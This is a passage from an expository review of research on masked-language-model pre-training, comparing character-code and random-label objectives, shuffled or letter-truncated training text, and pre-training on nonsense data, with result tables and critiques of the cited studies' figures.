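$$\text{original} : \text{shuffled} : \text{random} \;=\; 0.8\,p(w \mid c) \;:\; 0.1\,s(w) \;:\; \frac{0.1}{V}$$

where $s(w)$ is the word's share of the surrounding text and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. (This is approximate because the program may have altered some of the context too.) Suppose that "cabinet" makes up 0.2% of a passage and the vocabulary has 50,000 entries. If the context gives "cabinet" a probability of 1% at some position, the chance that it is original there is about 98%. If the context gives it a probability of one in 100,000, the chance is about 4%, and the token has most likely come from elsewhere in the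 passage. To tell these cases apart, the model has to estimate how well the word fits its context, which is what MLM trains it to estimate for every word in the vocabulary.

The weak results came from two of the other objectives. In Token Type, the model predicts whether a masked token is a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "is"), a digit, a punctuation mark or a content word. People would find these categories far more natural than ASCII codes, but they are much less informative about grammar. "Is", "was", "are" and "were" are all stop words, so in the example above, working out the number of "keys" or the tense would not help the model predict the label. The coarse-label argument correctly predicts this weak result, but the distinction between linguistic and non-linguistic objectives does not.

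Shuffle, in which the model only detects tokens that have moved within the text, is harder to explain this way, because the task should require a good deal of knowledge about word order. However, its weak result was at BASE, where its learning rate was much lower than at the smaller sizes, and at MEDIUM it came within half a point of S+R. The learning rate seems a more likely cause of the weak result than the task.

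### Adding characters to the label

If First Char's problem is that its labels are too coarse, finer labels should help. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) tested this by having models predict the first or last $n$ characters of each masked token. They counted the distinct labels for each $n$ in RoBERTa's 50,265-token vocabulary, whose tokens average 5.7 characters. The one-character version has more classes than First Char because it gives each digit, punctuation mark and other symbol its own class, while First Char groups them by type.

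Besides GLUE, they used SQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They also trained a parser on top of each model and measured how often it both linked a word to the word it depends on and correctly labelled the grammatical relation between them.

| Target | Classes | GLUE | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Char | 29 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 |
| First 1 character | 256 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
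| First 2 characters | 2,360 | 78.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| First 3 characters | 9,508 | 78.8 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| First 4 characters | 20,485 | 79.0 | 87.9 | 88.8 |
| First 5 characters | 28,684 | 78.9 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| First 9 characters | 40,132 | 78.9 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| Whole token (MLM) | 50,265 | 80.8 | 88.1 | 88.8 |

SQuAD and parsing scores mostly rise with the number of classes until the label covers four characters, then level off near MLM's scores. On the tasks with more than 5,000 training examples, the correlation between the number of classes and the score ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. It was much weaker on the two smallest tasks, where scores also vary more between fine-tuning runs.

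The differences are modest given how much the labels change. The First Char model chooses among 29 answers instead of 50,265, yet it scores only 2.5 points lower than MLM on SQuAD and one point lower on parsing. Most of the SQuAD loss comes from selecting the wrong part of the passage. The First Char model's answer had no overlap with the correct one on 8.8% of the questions, compared with 6.6% for MLM. On the remaining questions, the First Char model scored 93.9 and MLM scored 94.4.

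Yamaguchi and colleagues found that matching MLM on one of the larger tasks took at least four characters, which means 20,485 classes for the first characters and 17,942 for the last. They say in the abstract that at least half of MLM's classes are needed, but 17,942 is only 35.7% of 50,265, the figure they give in their conclusion.

Even the lower threshold depends on small differences. The two models that predicted four characters scored 89.6 and 89.4 on the GLUE task QNLI, against 89.2 for MLM. The standard deviations across fine-tuning runs on that task are between 0.1 and 0.3 for these three models, and each objective had only one pre-training run. A second run might easily move the threshold to three or five characters. Predicting four characters also saves only 18% to 20% of the computation, compared with 31% for First Char, so there may be little practical reason to choose it over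 predicting the whole token.

The GLUE scores fit the coarse-label explanation less well. Predicting the first nine characters instead of just the first (First Char) raises the average by 0.7 points. Predicting the whole token raises it by another 1.9, although nine characters already cover most tokens completely. (Many of the 10,000 lost classes probably come from ignoring the marker that shows whether a token follows a space.) If the number of classes were the main factor, most of the improvement should have come from the first step.

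About three quarters of that last jump comes from two tasks, CoLA and RTE. RTE has only 2,500 training examples, and the nine-character model's standard deviation there is 4.5 points, so chance could explain part of the jump. Another possible cause is the output layer. Yamaguchi and colleagues put a plain linear layer on top of BERT for the character objectives, while BERT's usual output layer for MLM has an extra transformation and shares weights with the input vectors. If their MLM model had the usual layer, the nine-character and whole-token models differed in their output layers as well as their labels.

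The number of classes is also a crude measure of how informative a label is. Replacing First Char's 29 classes with 256 lowers the GLUE score slightly, perhaps because most of the added classes are symbols that rarely occur in English text. The argument depends on which distinctions the labels preserve and how often those distinctions come up.

English marks number and tense mostly at the ends of words, so predicting last characters should teach a model more grammar than predicting first ones. In the worked example, both singular verbs end in "s" and both plural ones in "e", so knowing the subject's number provides a full bit of information about the last letter, as it does with "play" and "plays". Scores on CoLA, the acceptability task, somewhat support this. The model that predicted the last character from 256 classes scored 54.8, and the one that predicted the first scored 48.6. Predicting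 last characters also gave higher scores at three, four, five and nine characters, though not at two.

This is suggestive at best, because predicting the first nine characters and predicting the last nine are nearly the same task, yet the two models differ by two points on CoLA. Random variation in training can apparently produce differences of that size.

Longer training didn't close the gap between First Char and MLM either. The 2023 models each processed 64 million sequences, apparently four times as many as in the 2022 study, but the gap on GLUE was only half a point smaller. Part of that reduction may be due to the learning rate, which this time was the same for First Char and MLM.

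In *Understanding the Role of Input Token Characters in Language Models*, Alajrami, Margatina and Aletras (2023) pre-trained models that could see only some of each token's characters. Given the same partial input, some models predicted only the corresponding characters of the hidden token, and others predicted the full token. The results on GLUE were similar, so here too it seems to have mattered little how detailed the target was.

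### What "random" could mean

The coarse-label argument works only if the label depends on the hidden word in a consistent way. Whether the Random objective meets this condition depends on an implementation detail. Alajrami and Aletras write that they "assign each masked token a class from 0 to 4 *randomly*", which could describe three different tasks.

If the program drew a new label every time the model encountered a masked token, the hidden word "are" might get a 3 once and a 1 the next time. Nothing in the context would help predict either label. The model could do no better than give each label a probability of one fifth, for a loss of 2.3 bits. No amount of training could reduce that loss, so training would not push the model to learn anything about English.

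The program might instead draw a label for each position in the corpus and keep it. If "are" in the tenth sentence of a novel has label 3, it has label 3 on every pass. The model could then lower its loss by memorising passages, but nothing it memorised about one sentence would help with another. Such memorisation would hardly have been feasible in the 2022 study. Masking 15% of 2.7 billion tokens gives about 400 million labels, and the models probably made about two passes through the text. If the program also picked new positions to mask on the later pass, most labels would have come up only once.

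Finally, the program might randomly draw one label for each entry in the vocabulary. "Are" would then have label 3 in every sentence, and the objective would be the same kind of task as ASCII. A model might even learn slightly more about grammar from it. ASCII codes already group words fairly arbitrarily, but adding an "s" to the end of a word doesn't change its code. With randomly drawn groups, "dog" and "dogs" would have different labels four times out of five.

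### What networks learn from random labels

Research on labels that are random but fixed for each example comes mostly from image recognition. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks learned to reproduce randomly assigned labels for a whole training set of photographs, with no change to the training settings. On new photographs from CIFAR10, which has ten categories, their error rate was 90%, the same as guessing. The theoretical treatise *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the standard conclusion that a network's capacity to fit its training data does not explain why it does well on new data.

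A network that memorises random labels may still learn something useful about its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. In some set-ups, it learned the new images' labels faster than a network trained from scratch, whether those labels were real or random. The researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training, so the faster learning was not simply due to larger weights.

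Their explanation concerns the first layer. Images vary more in some directions than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to get brighter or darker together. Maennel and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training on random labels aligns the statistics of the first-layer weights with these directions. The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor the labels favour any direction, so any preferred directions in the trained weights must come from the images. The researchers found the same alignment in experiments with real photographs.

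The benefit was not reliable. With a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the pre-trained network learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. Maennel and colleagues trace this to the later layers, which had specialised in the random labels and contained many units that no longer responded to new images. In both set-ups, the final accuracy on real labels was lower than without the random pre-training. Random-label pre-training therefore sometimes sped up early learning, whereas pre-training on text improves final scores.

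The symmetry argument might extend to labels that the program redraws every time. Each update to a first-layer unit is a multiple of the input, so even updates driven by noise depend on how the inputs vary. In a language model, words that appear in the same sentence would receive updates from the same random errors, and their vectors might come to reflect which words occur together. This is speculation, because Maennel and colleagues worked with images whose labels stayed fixed, and a Transformer trained on text differs from their networks in many ways.

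### Which kind of random label did the 2022 study use?

The written evidence slightly supports one label per vocabulary entry. In their 2023 paper, Alajrami and colleagues say that earlier work, including the 2022 study, used objectives such as "tokens grouped in arbitrary random classes". This wording suggests that each token keeps its class, but it could equally be a loose description of ASCII. The Hugging Face page for *bert-rand-base* describes the objective only as "a random pre-training objective" and refers readers to the paper. A firm answer would require checking the code that Alajrami and Aletras released.

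The scores are evidence that the labels did not change at every exposure. On BShift, the probe for swapped neighbouring words, a published BERT with untrained weights scored 50.1, which is chance. The Random models scored 68.9 at BASE, 74.2 at MEDIUM and 71.0 at SMALL. In the BASE model, the score stays at exactly 50 through the sixth layer and then climbs to its peak at the eleventh, and First Char shows the same pattern with a higher peak. A network seems unlikely to develop this sensitivity to word order from an objective that never rewarded it. Memorising labels for individual positions does not explain it much better, because any given label would rarely have come up again.

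But having one label per vocabulary entry doesn't fully explain the scores either. If it did, Random should do about as well as ASCII, yet it trailed ASCII on GLUE by 3.6 points at MEDIUM and 2.3 at SMALL, where both objectives had the same learning rate. An unlucky grouping could be the reason. A few tokens, such as "the" and the comma, make up a large share of any English text, and if several of them fell in the same class, the labels would be less informative than usual. Repeating the experiment with several random groupings would show how much the grouping matters.

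This uncertainty affects how to interpret the whole 2022 experiment. Random can serve as the meaningless objective only if its labels carry no consistent information about the hidden words. If each word kept its label, the experiment has no meaningless objective, and the seven-point gap between Random and MLM at the smaller sizes is another estimate of how much scores drop when labels identify the hidden words less precisely.

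## How much survives when word order or spelling is removed from the training text?

The model that learned to predict character codes was still trained on ordinary English. Its labels were crude, but the words around each blank were intact and in the right order, so it could learn grammar from them. Other researchers kept the MLM objective and corrupted the text instead. If a model does well on GLUE because it learns syntax in pre-training, pre-training it on scrambled sentences should lower its scores sharply.

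### Shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, ran this experiment on the 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa. They trained each model for 100,000 steps on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia, processing about 80 times as many tokens as in the 2022 comparison of five objectives. They pre-trained each version three times, so the results should depend less on the random starting point.

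Before training, a program rearranged the words of each sentence at random, leaving none in its original place. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" might become "table the are cabinet to on the keys the". The model then learned to fill in blanks in the scrambled sentences. In milder versions, the program kept runs of two, three or four neighbouring words together and shuffled the runs.

Sinha and colleagues also trained two models for comparison, and fine-tuned a baseline that had not been pretrained. The first model trained on words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so the words in a "sentence" were chosen independently of each other. The second trained on normal text but received no information about the tokens' positions. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) describes BERT without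 that information as "essentially a bag-of-words representation".

They fine-tuned all the models on unshuffled examples. Besides GLUE, they used PAWS, in which the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" differ in meaning only because of their word order. The last column below averages the scores on PAWS and the six GLUE tasks scored by accuracy.

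| Pre-training text | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.5 | 88.7 |
| Shuffled runs of four words | 83.8 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 87.3 |
| Shuffled runs of three words | 83.8 | 94.0 | 40.8 | 86.9 |
| Shuffled runs of two words | 83.5 | 93.5 | 50.8 | 86.6 |
| Shuffled single words | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31.1 | 85.3 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 0.9 | 70.1 |
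| Normal, without positions | 63.4 | 57.2 | 2.4 | 71.0 |
| None (untrained) | 65.7 | 56.6 | 8.1 | 67.3 |

Shuffling all the words within each training sentence lowered the average score by only 3.3 points, while training on words drawn at random according to their frequency lowered it by more than 18. Normal pre-training improved on the untrained network by about 21 points, and pre-training on fully shuffled sentences kept about five sixths of that gain. Even on PAWS, the fully shuffled model scored within five points of the normal one.

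Sinha and colleagues also report these losses as percentages, but their figures don't follow their stated formula, which first subtracts the score of random guessing. The published losses of 3.6% on MNLI and 5.1% on PAWS come from dividing by the whole score. With guessing subtracted, they are about 6% and 11%, and the loss on RTE rises from 7% to 22%. These are still moderate losses for a model that had never seen an English sentence in order before fine-tuning.

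The CoLA scores are the most relevant ones for grammar, but they are too erratic to interpret. Their standard deviation is 21 points for the normal model and 32 for the model trained on shuffled runs of four words. When the researchers reshuffled single words with different random seeds, the score went from 31 to 50.

The corpus needed reshuffling because the program had originally used the same seed for every sentence. Sentences of the same length therefore got the same rearrangement, which a model might have learned to undo. With varied seeds, the MNLI score barely changed (82.6 to 82.9) and the PAWS score rose from 89.7 to 92.0, so the models don't seem to have benefited from the regularity. This check may be weaker than it looks, because the paper's text describes a different seed for every sentence, but a table caption describes a different seed for each large portion of the corpus,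 which would leave the regularity in place within each portion.

### Learning word order during fine-tuning

A model pretrained on fully shuffled text could do well either because the tasks don't require word order or because it learns what it needs about word order during fine-tuning. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues also shuffled the fine-tuning examples, then tested the models on normal sentences.

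When the labelled examples were shuffled too, the fully shuffled model's score on MNLI fell only from 82.6 to 79.9, so a model can evidently classify most of these sentence pairs correctly without ever training on an ordered sentence. On PAWS, its score fell from 89.7 to 73.3, and the normally pre-trained model's fell from 94.5 to 72.0. PAWS therefore does require word order, but a model can learn most of what it needs for the task from ordered labelled examples.

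This makes the size of the labelled dataset important. The researchers measured how well the models predicted new examples after fine-tuning on samples of 64 to 10,000 examples. The normally pre-trained model did better on every task, and the gap was large on CoLA, RTE and PAWS. A deficit that would be obvious with a few hundred training examples can therefore go unnoticed on benchmarks with tens or hundreds of thousands.

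### Two kinds of test, two different pictures

Sinha and colleagues tested the models before any fine-tuning. They used trained probes and also masked-word tests like those for minimal pairs, which need no trained classifier.

| Test | Normal | Shuffled single words | Drawn by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained probes* | | | |
| Tense | 87.8 | 87.9 | 68.5 |
| SubjNum | 85.1 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| TopConst | 78.3 | 70.9 | 61.5 |
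| CoordInv | 70.9 | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| BShift | 81.8 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| Linking words in a parse | 87.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| *Grammatical or ungrammatical form* | | | |
| Agreement in Wikipedia sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Constructed minimal pairs | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

On the probes for tense and number, the model trained on shuffled text does about as well as the normal one, and on ObjNum it does better, 83.4 to 75.9. Averaged word vectors also did well on such probes. On BShift and CoordInv, which are harder to pass without word order, the shuffled model is barely ahead of the model trained on randomly drawn words.

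The ASCII model from the character-code experiment was trained on far less text than the shuffled model but scored higher on BShift, 82.7 against 58.4. The comparison is rough, because Alajrami and Aletras reported the best layer and Sinha and colleagues used only the last. Still, replacing the words to be predicted with five arbitrary codes seems to have harmed the model's sensitivity to word order much less than shuffling the text did.

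The model trained on randomly drawn words saw no sentence structure in its training text, yet it scored 80.1 on the parsing probe, slightly above the shuffled model. Most of that score must come from the probe's own training and from the identities of the words. When Sinha and colleagues used a stronger parser, the differences between models nearly disappeared. On one of the two datasets, all the models scored between 90.5 and 91.2, and the fully shuffled model scored highest.

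The tests without a classifier separate the models much more clearly. The Wikipedia sentences have at least one other noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The normal model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 91.2% of them, and the shuffled model did so in 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the model trained on intact runs of four words reached only 66.9%. Accuracy understates the gap, because it counts a success even when the correct form is only slightly more probable. In sentences with one intervening noun, the normal model gave the correct verb a probability 25 percentage points higher than the incorrect one on average. For the shuffled model, the difference was 0.08 points.

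The constructed pairs show more clearly what the shuffled model had learned. It scored 86.0 on simple agreement, as in "The boys eat", compared with 95.3 for the normal model. Plural nouns and plural verbs often occur in the same sentence, in any order, so a model can learn this association from shuffled text. But when a clause such as "that the guards like" comes between subject and verb, the sentence contains two nouns, and the model has to identify the subject. On these pairs, the shuffled model's score fell to 60.2, while the normal model still scored 90.0.

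The two models scored about the same (68.7 and 68.1) on a third set of agreement sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals. But even the normal model did badly on this set, and the standard deviations were 12 and 14 points.

### Words that occur together

Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked models succeed on downstream tasks mostly because they learn "higher-order word cooccurrence statistics". These statistics describe which words turn up in the same sentence, and "higher-order" means that the model uses combinations of several words, not only pairs. For example, "bank", "interest" and "loan" in any order suggest different missing words from "bank", "river" and "fishing". The researchers see BERT as a descendant of word2vec, an earlier method that learned one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other.

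Sinha and colleagues also shuffled words across stretches of up to 512 tokens, mixing many sentences together. The seven-task average fell by about 10 points, compared with 3.3 when words were shuffled only within sentences. A large part of what a model learns from shuffled sentences therefore depends on information about which words belong to the same sentence, which is itself a modest piece of linguistic structure.

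Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Word Order Matters when you Increase Masking*, offer a reason why word order might matter so little for MLM itself. They used sentences from an artificial grammar with known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible prediction for a blank, both from the ordered context and from the same words in no order. With a single blank, the two predictions were nearly the same, and a BERT without position information did about as well as an ordinary one. Masking more words made the two predictions diverge further, and only the model with position information stayed close to the best prediction from the ordered context.

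Missing words can often be predicted from the other words in the sentence, regardless of their order, at least in a small language with fixed word order. Order may matter more in English. Lasri and colleagues mention earlier work in which removing position information from a RoBERTa model made its word predictions much worse.

### Word order that leaked through the shuffling

The shuffled model averaged 85.3, far above the 71.0 of the model without position information, which suggests that it learned more than which words share a sentence. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled text still contained traces of word order, which partly explains the gap.

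The main leak arose because the program shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them into subwords. A word like "preposterous" might land anywhere in the sentence, but its pieces "prepo", "ster" and "ous" would stay side by side and in the right order. The pieces immediately before and after a blank in the middle of such a word help to fill it, so the model could learn to use position information even though the words were in random order.

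A random shuffle also leaves some neighbouring words together by chance, about one pair per sentence on average, however long the sentence is. That hardly matters in a thirty-word sentence, but in a five-word sentence it is one pair out of four.

Sentence length provides another, minor cue. Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so a word gives a slight clue about where its sentence is likely to end. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this by training small models on randomly drawn words. The model's position vectors developed a regular pattern when the words in short and long sentences came from different distributions, but not when all the words came from the same one.

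They also tested the full-size models that Sinha and colleagues had released. A simple classifier received a model's vectors for two words from a normal sentence and predicted which word came first. After 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time with the normal model, 71.8% with the shuffled model and 50.2% with the model that had no position information. It would be misleading to call this knowledge of English word order, because the normal and shuffled models receive each word's position as input.

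The classifier's success shows only that the shuffled model encodes positions, which training would not have encouraged if positions had been useless.

Shuffling words before tokenization does leak some information about order, but the leak's effect on the GLUE scores is unknown. Ravishankar and colleagues compared shuffling before and after tokenization only in small models, which they never meant to fine-tune. Those models had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, a tenth of RoBERTa's, so the tokenizer would have split far more words and the leak would have been larger. Measuring the effect would require pre-training a full-size model on text shuffled after tokenization and fine-tuning it on the same tasks.

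Another of their experiments helps explain why the model without position information did so badly. Sinha and colleagues had withheld positions from it in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Ravishankar and colleagues gave it randomly initialised position vectors just before fine-tuning, but its scores improved only on MNLI, where adding random noise also helped slightly. Apparently the labelled examples are not enough for a model to learn to use positions from scratch. A plausible account is that pre-training on shuffled text teaches a model to use positions, and fine-tuning then teaches it as much English word order as the task requires.

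### Harder tasks than GLUE

Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the released models on WinoGrande and on tasks from SuperGLUE, a more difficult successor to GLUE. Several of these tasks depend on who did what to whom. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader can work out who "he" is only by knowing that Sid did the explaining. Both names fit the topic equally well, so knowing which words tend to occur together helps little.

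The fully shuffled model scored an average of 8.1 points lower than the normal one on six tasks that they consider sensitive to context, but only 1.75 points lower on the other two, MultiRC and COPA. The last column below shows what share of the normal model's lead over the frequency-only model the shuffled model keeps.

| Task | Normal | Shuffled single words | Drawn by frequency | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
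| MultiRC (questions on a passage) | 67.8 | 66.2 | 52.6 | 89% |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps about a news story) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 31.0 | 71% |
| COPA (choosing a cause or effect) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 56.1 | 65% |
| CB (does the writer accept a claim?) | 88.2 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 62% |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 67.4 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 56% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.7 | 52% |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 36% |
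| WSC (resolving a pronoun) | 73.5 | 62.9 | 65.1 | none |

The same calculation gives 82% for the seven tasks that Sinha and colleagues averaged, so most of these tasks do depend more on word order. But the division into six sensitive tasks and two insensitive ones looks less convincing. COPA lost only 1.9 points, but the normal model's lead was only 5.5 points. ReCoRD lost the most points, 12.4, but kept 71% of a very large lead. The two pronoun tasks show the clearest dependence on word order, because pre-training on shuffled text helps them little or not at all. Each score is an average of three runs, with no measure of spread, so small differences between tasks may not mean much.

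Most of what pre-training adds to a model's GLUE scores does not require training on words in their natural order, even if leaked subword order accounts for some of the shuffled models' success. But the claim in Sinha and colleagues' subtitle that word order matters "for little" in pre-training is too broad. It fails for pronouns and for subject-verb agreement when other nouns come between the subject and the verb, and it partly fails when labelled examples are scarce. They anticipated some of this, writing that their results might be a reason to build more demanding tests.

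### Normally trained encoders do use word order

Ordinary masked models may still use word order, even though a model can do without it on GLUE. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested two normally trained multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, on scrambled sentences. They masked one content word per sentence and counted how often the model's top guess was exactly right.

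In English, fully scrambling the word order reduced mBERT's accuracy from 21.9% to 1.6% and XLM-R's from 30.3% to 0.6%. In Russian, where case endings often mark subject and object regardless of word order, mBERT's accuracy still fell from 27.6% to 0.8%. Accuracy fell similarly in German, Spanish and Chinese. Shuffling only the content words reduced accuracy less, and XLM-R still reached 16.6% in English.

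These drops are far larger than any in the shuffled pre-training experiments, but they combine two effects. A scrambled sentence lacks word order, and it is also unlike anything the model saw in training. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate the two. Results from Sinha and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity accounts for a good part of the drop. After ordinary fine-tuning, their normally pre-trained model fell from 86.1 to 68.1 when tested on shuffled MNLI sentences, while the one pre-trained on shuffled text fell only from 82.6 to 76.7.

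Most recent work on perturbed training text uses models that predict the next word. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), for example, trains GPT-2 models on altered versions of nine languages, including some in which parts of each sentence are shuffled or reversed. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) includes an encoder, LTG-BERT, alongside GPT-2, and changes the word order of English and Japanese by consistent rules instead of at random. It applies the same rules to the sentences of BLiMP, so that no model is tested on an unfamiliar word order. This design can test whether a model needs the natural order of English or just some consistent order.

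### Keeping only some of the letters

Alajrami and colleagues (2023) kept the words in order but removed most of their letters. A model limited to first letters would receive "the cat sat" as "t c s". Its vocabulary had 36 entries, compared with about 50,000 for the model trained on full words. Each model's fine-tuning input was truncated in the same way as its pretraining input.

The last column below gives scores for a control, in which the researchers took the ordinary full-word model and fine-tuned it on truncated words.

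| Letters kept | "phone" becomes | GLUE | CoLA | GLUE, full-word model fine-tuned on these letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | phone | 81.0 | 58.0 | |
| First | p | 62.0 | 9.4 | 60.3 |
| Last | e | 60.1 | 12.1 | 57.5 |
| First two | ph | 68.5 | 11.8 | 65.7 |
| First and last | pe | 70.6 | 27.3 | 65.5 |
| First three | pho | 75.5 | 39.3 | 68.2 |
| First, middle and last | poe | 76.6 | 47.6 | 67.7 |
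| Vowels | oe | 63.6 | 8.7 | 61.1 |
| Consonants | phn | 78.7 | 52.1 | 68.0 |

Alajrami and colleagues report that the first-letter model retains about 77% of the full-word model's performance on GLUE and 90% on SuperGLUE. The latter figure comes from dividing 63.2 by 70.2, the two models' averages on six tasks. But always choosing the most common answer scores 55.0 on those tasks, and a model that had learned nothing would "retain" 78% by this measure. The share of the improvement over guessing is

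$$\frac{63.2 - 55.0}{70.2 - 55.0} = \frac{8.2}{15.2} \approx 54\%$$

The correction lowers the retained share less for consonants, from 96% to 84%. On CoLA, where guessing scores zero, the first-letter model kept only 16% of the full-word score (9.4 against 58.0).

Pre-training on first letters accounts for only part of the 54%. In the control, the full-word model, which had not been pre-trained on first letters, scored 60.3 on GLUE after fine-tuning on them, only 1.7 points below the model that had. Most of the first-letter model's score therefore seems to come from fine-tuning, which can pick up associations between letters and labels. Pre-training on truncated text helps more when more of each word is left. The advantage over the control is 8.9 points for first, middle and last letters and 10.7 for consonants.

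First and last letters carry different information. English mostly marks tense and number at the ends of words, and the model trained on only last letters scored 84.1 on Tense and 83.6 on SubjNum, compared with 63.4 and 61.2 for the model trained on only first letters. First letters were slightly better for GLUE as a whole, perhaps because they do more to identify the word. Neither model did well on BShift, with scores of 56.0 and 57.3 against 88.5 for full words. Their training text kept the original word order, but that order is hard to learn from when so many words look alike.

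### Sorting the letters inside words

Consonants alone work so well because they usually identify the word. A model that treats each word as a single token has no access to its spelling, so replacing "phone" with "phn" makes no difference as long as no other word is also shortened to "phn". The same is true of any respelling that keeps different words distinct.

Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, trained small BERT models from scratch on different versions of Wikipedia text, with a new tokenizer for each. One version kept each word's first and last letters and put the rest in alphabetical order, so "embedding" became "ebddeimng". A more extreme version sorted all the letters in words with four or more letters.

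Sorting the letters within words makes few of them indistinguishable. In the British National Corpus, which has about 1.1 million distinct word forms, sorting the inner letters merges only 1,372 of them with another word, and sorting all the letters merges 13,904. Some of these are very common, such as "from" and "form", but context usually shows which one is meant. When Sperduti and Moreo masked such words in ordinary sentences and gave BERT the possible originals to choose from, it chose correctly about 97% of the time.

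The GLUE average was 71.2 for clean text, 67.5 with inner letters sorted and 69.4 with all letters sorted. The more destructive treatment unexpectedly did less harm, but this may be due to chance because Sperduti and Moreo trained only one model of each kind. Training the inner-sorted model four times as long raised its average to 70.9, while the fully sorted model stayed at 69.4. They take this as a sign that sorting all the letters destroys information that inner sorting preserves. However, they didn't give the clean model the same extra training, so it is unclear whether the inner-sorted model caught up.

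CoLA scores again fell most, from 19.5 for the clean model to 10.6 and 7.2 for the sorted models, and longer training raised the sorted models' scores only to 13.8 and 8.3. All of these scores, including the clean model's, are poor because the training was so short. Merged words are too few to easily explain the drop, and the tokenizer may be a better explanation. A tokenizer can split "jumps" into "jump" and "s", but sorting the inner letters turns "jump" and "jumps" into "jmup" and "jmpus", which no longer share a stem. The ending "s" appeared as a separate token 29 million times in the clean text, compared with 18 million in the inner-sorted text and 16 million in the fully sorted text. If "jmup" and "jmpus" are unrelated tokens, the model has to learn the grammar of each one separately.

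## Can training on nonsense or non-language data replace training on text?

Shuffled sentences still contain English words, so a model can learn from them which words tend to occur together. Some researchers have removed language and pre-trained networks on meaningless strings, matched brackets, computer code or piano music. A network trained this way starts fine-tuning with no knowledge of English, so if it does better than one that was not pre-trained, the improvement must come from something more general.

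Almost any pre-training, even on nonsense, might help by correcting starting weights that are too large or too small, which may make a network learn badly during fine-tuning. Pre-training might also teach operations that are useful for any sequence, such as copying a token or finding an earlier occurrence of it.

Researchers often report the result as a share of the improvement that pre-training on text brings over no pre-training. A share of 65% means that a network can get 65% of the improvement without any language. The text-trained model may have gained that much of its own improvement differently, since different skills can lead to the same score.

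### Summaries by a model trained on nonsense words

Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, generated documents from a made-up vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings, such as "aaa" and "baa", drawing each word independently at random. They then generated a "summary" of each document by applying three of 21 simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contains a certain keyword.

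The network was a small T5, a Google design in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. The researchers pre-trained it on 100,000 nonsense documents and summaries, then fine-tuned it on real ones. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The published T5 had learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, a task close to MLM.

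| Summaries of | No pre-training | Nonsense | Same operations on Wikipedia | Published T5 | Share from nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (CNN and Daily Mail) | 9.9 | 35.2 | 34.1 | 39.4 | 86% |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 105% |
| News (XSum) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 29.2 | 36% |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 19.2 | 24.7 | 38% |

Models trained on nonsense did nearly as well as models trained on text on the first two datasets, which have long summaries, but much worse on the other two, which have short ones.

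On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, most of the benefit seems to come from learning to copy. In one pre-training task, the model reproduces a whole nonsense document and fills in a masked stretch. The missing words are random, so the model can't work them out, but it can learn to copy the rest. This task alone raised the score to 34.5. When Krishna and colleagues had the model output only the missing words, the score was 10.2, about the same as without pre-training. They also tested an older kind of network with a built-in mechanism for copying words from the input. Pre-training on nonsense barely changed its score, from 29.7 to 29.8.

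Copying explains the basketball results less well. In another task, the model reads the first half of a nonsense document and writes the second half, which is unrelated to the first. Training on this task still raised the basketball score from 4.0 to 33.7. Perhaps the untrained network was in a bad state for fine-tuning.

### How much comes from better starting weights?

In *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, Wu, Li and Liang (2022) pre-trained a small T5 on even simpler tasks. In Identity, the model copies its input, so "a d e a a" becomes "a d e a a". In Set, the model must check whether each token has occurred before and copy it only if it hasn't, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b".

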